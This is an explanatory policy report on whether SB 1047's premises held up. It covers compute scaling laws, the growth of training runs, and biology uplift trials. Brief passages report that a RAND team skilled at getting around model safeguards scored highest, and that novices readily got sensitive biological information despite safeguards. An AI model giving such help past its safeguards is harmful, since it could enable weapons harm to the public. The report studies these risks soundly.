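C is the training compute, and A and α take different values for each test. The researchers trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curve to the smaller runs, and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve popular tests, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school-level maths problems.

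This is good evidence that accuracy can follow a law. But when fitting the curve, Krajewski and colleagues left out any run that scored less than five points above random guessing, because such results were too noisy. Their formula therefore describes how a skill grows once a model has it. It can't be used to predict when a skill that no model has yet will appear, which is what Wiener's warning signs were about. Their biggest runs also used only about 4 × 10^22 operations, 1/2,500 of the bill's threshold.

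OpenAI had extrapolated further with GPT-4. According to the Apple team, the company predicted the model's average result on a set of programming problems from training runs that used a thousandth of the compute, although some individual problems did not follow the trend.

Other recent work falls between these results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of looking for a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for a standard curve, but it requires data on how accuracy on the task has changed so far. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the field and describes the record as mixed, since a well-chosen measure removes only some of the irregularity. It also cites a finding that loss tracks ability quite closely as long as the training data stays the same. Rival companies do not share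 their training data, so this finding is more useful within one laboratory than to a regulator comparing several.

The study closest to Wiener's premise is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They gathered results from about 7,000 models, most of them fine-tuned after their initial training. For each level of compute used in that initial training, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded. At 10^24 operations, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest category of a maths competition test, and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

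On four of the six tests, a curve fitted to one period's models predicted the next period's ceiling well, with the share of models below it within about two percentage points of the share expected. The exceptions were instruction following, to a small extent, and maths, where the best score at a given level of compute kept rising. Before fine-tuning, scores tracked compute much less closely, and a model with more compute quite often scored below one with less. Compute seems to be a better guide to what people can eventually get out of a model than to how it performs just after initial training. That suits the bill rather well, because its drafters worried about what outsiders might do with a model later.

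### The sceptics and the disappointments of 2024

In June 2024, while the bill was in the Assembly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay on "AI scaling myths" in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They accepted that the scaling laws were strikingly regular but argued that people misread them. The laws forecast how well a model predicts the next word, they argued, which almost no user cares about. The emergence of new abilities "is not governed by any law-like behavior", so although bigger models had gained new abilities so far, nothing guaranteed that the next one would.

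They argued that if language models mostly learn tasks that their training data already contains, more data will eventually stop helping, because the data will already include every task it ever will. They also doubted that developers could find much more good data, which could limit the growth of training runs. And they pointed out that a trend can stop without warning. Processor and airliner speeds both rose for decades, then levelled off when manufacturers decided that further gains were not worth the cost.

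By mid-2024 the largest model in a family was often no longer the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price, and Google's and OpenAI's line-ups showed the same pattern. The researcher Sara Hooker later used public rankings to make a similar case. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarizes one of her examples, in which Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon with 180 billion.

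These comparisons are stronger evidence against parameter count as a predictor of capability than against training compute. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the smaller models were trained for longer, and they expected training compute to keep rising for the time being. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10^23 operations. That is more than Chinchilla, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

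AI systems have now proved mathematical results that no human had, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that models may be unable to go much beyond their training data. But larger pre-training runs alone did not produce those systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion was about scaling "alone". Their claim that it "remains anyone's guess" which abilities will appear at the next order of magnitude has held up better. They meant it as an objection to confident forecasts, though a supporter of SB 1047 could have quoted it as a reason to test models.

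About six weeks after Newsom's veto, news reports seemed to support the sceptics. The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models, as Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recount in *Is AI progress slowing down?* Employees told reporters that the new models were falling short of expectations, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. The trouble was with pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, which until then had used nearly all of the compute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been predicting since 2022 that progress would stall, wrote in Fortune (2025) that scaling laws, like Moore's law about computer chips, were observations that might stop holding.

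The reports were second-hand, and they compared the models with what people had hoped for. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, objected that "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. In the worked example above, a company that spent ten times as much on pre-training and got a loss 2.5% lower would be exactly on the curve, but its customers might hardly notice. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* took much the same view at the time, saying that scaling still worked at a technical level but that users were noticing slower improvement.

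So the disappointments are weak evidence against the scaling laws, but better evidence against the assumption, common in 2024, that each drop in loss would bring a gain in usefulness like the one people saw from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, between the legislature's last vote and the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Such reasoning models still begin with ordinary pre-training. The developer then trains the model by reinforcement learning on a large number of problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in maths and programming. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Over time the model learns to split a problem into parts, check its work and go back when something fails.

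The other factor is inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 100-token reply uses about a hundred times as much, none of which counts as training compute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes these models' skill at multi-step tasks to the combination of larger-scale reinforcement learning and search while the model is in use.

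The simplest way to use inference compute is to let a model try again. Krajewski and colleagues measured this on programming problems, counting a success if any of several attempts passed the test. The pass rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and it rose faster for models with more training compute, so in their data the two kinds of compute reinforced each other. This works well in programming because a test identifies the correct attempt. Where answers are hard to check, more attempts may only produce more answers to choose from.

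The maths result in Zhang and colleagues fits this account. On tests of knowledge, models that had only been pre-trained already scored close to the best anyone achieved at that level of compute, but on maths they scored far below it. Most of the available gain in maths therefore came from what developers did after pre-training, and they kept getting better at it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a conference in November 2024 that "we are seeing the emergence of a new scaling law" for inference compute. Marcus called this a shell game. He argued that the original promise, that performance would follow from parameters, data and training compute, was in trouble, and that the industry had replaced it with a different promise under the same name.

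He has a point about the substitution, and it applies to SB 1047 as well. The broad idea that more computing power makes more capable AI still held at the end of 2024. Wiener's narrower premise related performance to training compute, which in early 2024 was used almost entirely for pre-training. Reinforcement learning is also training, so a run that used a lot of it would count under the bill's wording. Inference compute would not count, and neither would a better training method that produced a more capable model with the same number of operations.

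The evidence since then fits the premise that capability rises with the compute used in pre-training, in reinforcement learning and when the model is run, and also with better methods and data. This premise gives stronger support than the original did to the bill's argument that models could become dangerous, because a stall in pre-training would leave other routes to a dangerous model. But it weakens the case for using training compute as the measure in the bill's threshold.

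According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, the March 2024 version of the bill also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The final text had no such clause.

### Capability trends up to late 2026

The best-known measure of overall progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR found that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019, through GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. This steady trend can't show how much training compute contributed, although people often cite it as proof that scaling works. METR plots time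 horizon against models' release dates, and over those years developers not only increased training compute but also improved their methods and data, added reinforcement learning and let models think for longer.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with one model, Gemini 4 Argon, above the trend, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind credited that model's score to more compute and to organisational investment. This is about as direct as the current evidence for Wiener's premise gets, since the company knows what resources it used. However, the evidence concerns only one model, DeepMind gave two explanations for its score, and the account does not separate pre-training from other uses of compute. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's senior leaders, described AI's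 help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared. It is the closest measure to the "average performance" in Wiener's statement, but an average can hide differences between models on particular kinds of work. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had roughly equal scores on the index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch gave both models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2.

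## Would training runs keep growing?

Wiener assumed in April 2024 that developers would soon train models with more compute than anyone had used before. He gave no evidence, but the trend at the time supported him. Training compute had been growing four- or fivefold a year, and the largest known run was already within a factor of two of the bill's threshold. Ten months later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a model trained with well over that amount. Growth since then has been uneven, and it is hard to track, partly because most leading developers don't publish how much compute they use.

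### The trend in 2024

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models and fits growth curves to its estimates of the compute used to train them. Its analysis of data up to May 2024 concluded that training compute was growing four to five times a year, which means doubling every five or six months. Compute for frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, had grown by a factor of 5.3 a year since 2010. The factor was 4.1 for notable models overall, and 5, 5 and 7 for the top models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta respectively. Scharre's projections, which reached the legislature that spring, used a doubling time of seven months.

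The figure is uncertain. Growth in training compute at the frontier seems to have slowed around 2018 to 4.2 times a year, or 3.3 counting two Go-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. For notable models after February 2022, Epoch's 90% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, so the most recent data could not confirm or refute the trend.

Epoch also calculated that fourfold annual growth from GPT-3, in May 2020, would have predicted training runs of 10^25 operations by March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra date from those two months, and Epoch estimates that they took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. The match is good, but it is not quite a forecast, because Epoch based the growth rate partly on the same models. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have had to allow for growth of between about three and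 seven times a year.

Anyone who extended the trend in training compute from Gemini Ultra would have expected a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by about June 2024, before the full Assembly voted on SB 1047.

### Power, chips, data and latency

Shortages of electricity or chips can end a trend like this. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated the largest training run that each of the main physical constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

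| Constraint | Supply Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Depends on network speed and chip design | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

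Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 2,000 times the bill's threshold.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about 4 × 10^25 operations, on 16,000 H100 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts, compared with about one gigawatt for a large aluminium smelter. Epoch later estimated that all AI data centres in the United States had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts, less than this single run would need. A company could spread the work over several sites, which is why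 the upper estimate for distributed training is so much higher.

Chip supply was limited by advanced packaging (mounting processors and memory together) and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch also allowed for rival companies splitting the supply and for some chips being used to serve customers.

The estimate for data is the least precise, with a high end more than 3,000 times the low end. The indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text. Epoch thought that images, video and audio might triple the usable supply, and that text written by AI models could add much more, but nobody knew how well models would learn from AI-written text.

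Latency was the most distant of the four limits. It restricts how fast a model can be trained, because each training step has to finish before the next begins. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less. A large enough model would therefore need more steps than it could complete in a reasonable time, however many chips it had.

Even the lowest figure in the table is 100 times the bill's threshold. Shortages could limit how far training runs went beyond 10^26, but they were very unlikely to stop developers from reaching it. The more serious doubt was whether investors would pay. Epoch wrote that scaling to 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars, but it mostly left that question aside.

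### The first models above 10^26

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Its estimate was 4.6 × 10^26. Grok-3 crossed the threshold about eight months later than the trend from Gemini Ultra predicted, but it was larger than the roughly 3 × 10^26 predicted for that month. To train it, xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days, a job that Epoch AI says typically takes one to two years.

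| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Multiple of the bill's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.4 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 |

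These numbers vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its methods, describes three ways to estimate a training run's total operations when the developer doesn't publish it. One applies the rule of thumb from the previous section, if the developer gives the model's size and the amount of training data. Another, for when the hardware and training time are public, multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and a utilisation rate, usually 30–50% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The two methods agree well for Llama 3.1. Counting from parameters and data gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while 16,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second, running for 72 days at 40% utilisation, gives 4.0 × 10^25.

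When neither kind of information is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is public, then finds the compute on that curve that matches the new model's score. In Epoch's tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because the method relies on the assumption that scores follow compute, its estimates can't serve as evidence for that relationship, and Epoch tells users to leave them out of analyses that test it.

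This close to the threshold, a factor of two can decide whether a model is above it. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is rough and seems to come from benchmark scores. But Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI system architect saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4 would be 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch's range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with the threshold in the middle. Only the two Grok models are clearly above the threshold.

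### Why GPT-5 was smaller than expected

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains.

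Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stages that follow it. Developers then adopted the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models, which Epoch roughly estimates can deliver the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For a model that would have used 100 units of compute for pre-training and one for post-training, this cuts the total from 101 units to 11.

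OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, suitable training problems were scarce, and Anthropic was ahead in programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

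This is an exception to Wiener's premise, but not a sign that OpenAI was losing interest in compute. Epoch estimated that the company's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that went on experiments, which don't count towards the compute of the final training run. Epoch also asked whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model that wrote training data for it.

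Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but the models they produced were no longer the best.

Epoch expected the dip to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and further increases would then noticeably raise total training compute.

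### Did growth resume in 2026?

Training runs would probably keep growing, though the public evidence is mostly about data centres and budgets. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was the first model OpenAI had pre-trained from scratch since GPT-4.5. This is evidence of a new run, but not of its size.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still says that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020. This is an average over the whole period, so growth could have been slower in the final year. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, then about a year old, as the largest known training run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates slower growth, 3.5 times a year, based on twelve models since 2012. It puts the frontier runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is less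 than Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, so it is probably low.

The hardware for much larger runs exists. The largest data centre on Epoch's November page, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days and 5 × 10^27 in 100 days. The 100-day figure is close to the size the largest run would have reached by that month if runs had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4. Colossus 2's owner may, however, be using it for many smaller jobs. Spending has also grown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023, although this also pays for running models for customers.

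Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so for a while their compute can grow faster than the supply if they take a larger share. After that, Epoch AI argues, their growth will depend on total chip production. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that this source of growth may end around 2027.

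*Slowdown After 2028* concludes that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around the time natural text runs out. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic. It considers current trends sustainable until 2030, but lists investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons they might end sooner. Either way, the slowdown would come long after the first models had passed 10^26.

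### Forecasts and the bill's timing

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast how many notable models would pass 10^26 operations in training. It projected the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, and assumed that other models would be distributed below it as they had been in the past. Its median forecast was 10 models by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its forecasts ranged from 10 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one.

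Epoch's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25, but only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. Adding Grok 4 brings the count to three. That is well short of ten, but it is a minimum, because eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, and the leading companies have released several generations of models since. The true count in December 2026 is very likely higher than three, but it isn't possible to tell from the public estimates whether it is anywhere near 30.

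Wiener and the White House officials before him had expected the next generation of models to reach 10^26 operations, and Grok-3 soon did. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would ordinarily have taken effect on January 1, 2025, the month before Grok-3's release. Epoch estimates that the training run lasted roughly 100 days, so xAI must have started it in 2024, too early for the bill's requirements for the period before training to have applied.

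Wiener and the Senate committee's staff were wrong to expect a generation of models to cross 10^26 operations together. The staff had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies at the frontier, but Epoch estimates that xAI crossed first. Wiener also wrote as if the frontier would move past 10^26 and stay there. If Epoch's figures are right, the bill's compute threshold would have covered Grok-3 in February 2025 but not GPT-5 in August.

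## Would more capable models be able to cause catastrophic harm?

Wiener's third premise was that the models of early 2024 were not yet dangerous but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might be. The best evidence on this concerns biological weapons, where researchers have run controlled trials. In the trials published in 2024, AI gave people little or no measurable help. By mid-2025, models made beginners about four times as accurate on biology problems done at a computer, but beginners in a laboratory did not finish the work any more often with AI than without it.

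### What the bill counted as a critical harm

The final text of SB 1047 listed four kinds of critical harm. To qualify, a harm had to be "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a derivative of one.

| Route | What has to happen | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Someone creates or uses such a weapon | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | A model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
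| Autonomous conduct | A model, with limited human oversight, does something that would be a crime if a human did it | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| Other grave harms to public safety and security | Left open | Comparable severity |

The California Legislature did not say how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties", and it set no dollar threshold for damage caused by weapons. A radiological device that made a city district unusable but hurt few people could have qualified only as a comparable harm. The Future of Life Institute had asked for property damage from weapons to count too, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the final text did not include it.

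The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. An attack on the power grid would clearly have qualified, but a $500 million theft from an online shop probably would not have. The theft might still have counted as autonomous conduct if a model had carried it out largely by itself.

Over the summer, legislators widened the bill's provision on harm caused by models acting autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a June draft that covered only conduct that would be a serious or violent felony. The final text covered any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if it led to death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. Fraud could therefore have qualified if the losses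 were large enough.

The bill also excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than the model. It excluded harms involving a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do. To count, a harm had to come from something the developer did in creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

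The exclusion for public information is easy to apply when an attacker asks a model for a fact that is also in an encyclopedia. It is harder to apply when a model spends weeks working out why an attacker's experiment keeps failing, because every fact the model uses might be public while the diagnosis is available nowhere else. A court would have had to decide whether that diagnosis was "information" an ordinary person could have found.

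The exclusion also affects which evidence is relevant, because the bill's standard was roughly what scientists call uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. In an uplift trial, researchers compare the results of a group that has the internet with those of a group that has the internet and AI.

### Capability, incident and harm

A capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, in the right conditions, while a critical harm is an actual event with casualties or damage. SB 1047 also defined a safety incident as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm in one of four ways: a model acting on its own in a way no user requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the controls on it, or unauthorized use of it to cause or enable such a harm.

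An incident does not have to cause damage. If someone had stolen the weights of a covered model that could help make weapons, the developer might have had to report the theft even if nobody ever used them. A model could also have a dangerous capability for years without any incident.

People on both sides of the debate conflated capability with harm. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability" in building biological weapons. Both statements could be true, since Lofgren was writing about harm and Wiener about capability.

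Lofgren and Wiener also offered thin evidence. Lofgren cited a paper on the effects of open models. Wiener relied on press reports, warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about their own models, and the opinions of experts, one of whom said the tools had gone "from absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. Neither cited the two controlled studies that had come out in January.

### The controlled studies of January 2024

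RAND tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). It assigned 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist group. Four teams had only the internet, while eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

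The teams without AI averaged 3.52, and the teams with AI averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The experts considered none of the teams' plans satisfactory.

With so few teams, the study could have missed a real effect. The published statistics imply a 95% margin of error of about one point either way, so AI could have raised the average score by up to about 0.8 points. That would have brought the average to only 4.3, and a score of 4 meant a plan with multiple flaws. The study is therefore good evidence that the models of 2023 could not help these teams produce a workable plan, but weaker evidence that they didn't help at all.

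One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. RAND was therefore partly testing the developers' safeguards, and someone who removed them might have got more help. To check this, RAND added a team skilled at getting around safeguards. That team scored 5.24, the highest of any, although fewer experts judged its plan and it skipped a review that had lowered the other teams' scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature. Two extra teams that had AI but little experience with either AI or biology came last and third from last, so who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

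These results are hard to square with the 2023 testimony of RAND's own Jeff Alstott that existing models could help attackers cause pandemics.

OpenAI ran a larger test on GPT-4, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions on five stages of making a biological threat, and outside specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI.

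The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students with it scored 0.25 points higher. GPT-4 did not make anyone faster, and none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI had set a strict standard for significance because it was making many comparisons, some of which will look impressive by chance. It said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been its only measure. This is fair to disclose, but researchers can make almost any study look significant by picking their best-looking measure afterwards.

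The experts knew more biology than the students, so they may have gained more because they asked better questions. But they also had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests, while the students had the ordinary one, and this could explain the difference instead.

### Refutation or early warning?

In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 users scored somewhat higher, and the sample was too small to detect anything but very large effects. Some readers still took the two studies as a refutation. A forum post that week covered both under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, which overstates OpenAI's result.

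OpenAI treated its result as a possible early warning. It described the uplift as "at most" mild but thought that later systems might give attackers sizable help. It also argued that the usual statistical standards are wrong for tests of dangerous abilities. Scientists set those standards mainly to avoid reporting effects that aren't real, but in these tests, missing a real effect may be much worse.

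The disagreement is partly about whether regulators must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe. The two studies failed to show danger, but they were small and could not rule it out, so how people interpret them depends on who they think has the burden of proof. The sceptics' best reply is that if developers must prove safety, almost any small study with a positive result becomes a warning. OpenAI conceded that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

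The studies support Wiener's view that the models of the day were not yet hazardous, but they give little support to his claim about warning signs. A gain of less than one point out of ten, which may be due to chance, is a weak basis for predicting mass casualties. The studies are even less useful for showing that later models would be harmless, because they did not test any. Asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June 2024 that it was "possible, but unlikely."

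### The company classifications of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Under the company's internal policy, a model needs a higher level of protection if it reaches a certain capability or if the company can't yet show that it is far enough below that capability. Level 3 protections are meant to stop people from using the model for extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing its weights.

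Anthropic adopted these protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution while it continued testing, without having determined that the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but with Opus 4 it could no longer confidently rule out the danger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's own trials had shown notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the decision. But they describe earlier uplift studies as very small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

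OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. It rated the agent "High" for biological and chemical risk, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition and had applied the rating as a precaution. Fortune (2025) went further than OpenAI, reporting the rating to mean that the model could give novices such help. In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating.

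Like Wiener in April 2024, both companies had in effect said that they could not rule out a hazardous capability. Their statements are better support for his premise than he had at the time, because the companies had tested these models and had cleared earlier ones. However, a high rating given as a precaution does not show that a model would help anyone build a weapon.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 fell below the bill's threshold. The warning signs had appeared more or less as Wiener predicted, but in at least one case without the substantially larger training run he had expected.

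### What novices could do with the models of 2025

Two trials published in February 2026 tested roughly the same generation of models with very different results.

Zhang and Knight's team gave biology novices difficult problems to work on at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts without it. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The samples were also small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tests, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks.

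The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

The other trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instructions or teaching except on safety. Their five tasks simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

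| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Finished the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Finished the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

In the top row, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main result, four people out of 77 succeeded, against five out of 76 in the other group. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Only the last difference in the table was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model, which suggested that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. That range probably excludes a gain close to the fourfold one in the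 computer-based trial.

In the laboratory trial, participants with AI got good instructions for growing cells and finished that task about six days sooner than those without it. But on a task that required exact genetic sequences and materials, the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any of the models. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think less of it, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

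When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, they found that for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached that step. As with the five-digit sum, steady progress on separate steps may at first barely increase the number of completed tasks and later increase it a lot. If so, the trial is a better warning sign than anything legislators had in 2024. But the AI group's advantage disappeared at the final stage of the molecular cloning task, and better models won't help if the remaining obstacle is manual skill. The results don't show which interpretation is right, and developers have released several newer generations of models since the trial ended in August 2025.

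### Cyberattacks and autonomous crime

None of these trials tested cyberattacks or crimes that a model might commit by itself. It would be a mistake to apply their results to those harms in the bill, because the main obstacle in the laboratory trial was turning knowledge into physical work. A cyberattack takes place entirely in software, so a model that can write working attack code and has access to a computer could carry out much of the attack itself, and the user's lack of skill would matter less.

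The bill's cyberattack provision applied whether a model conducted an attack itself or gave precise instructions for one.

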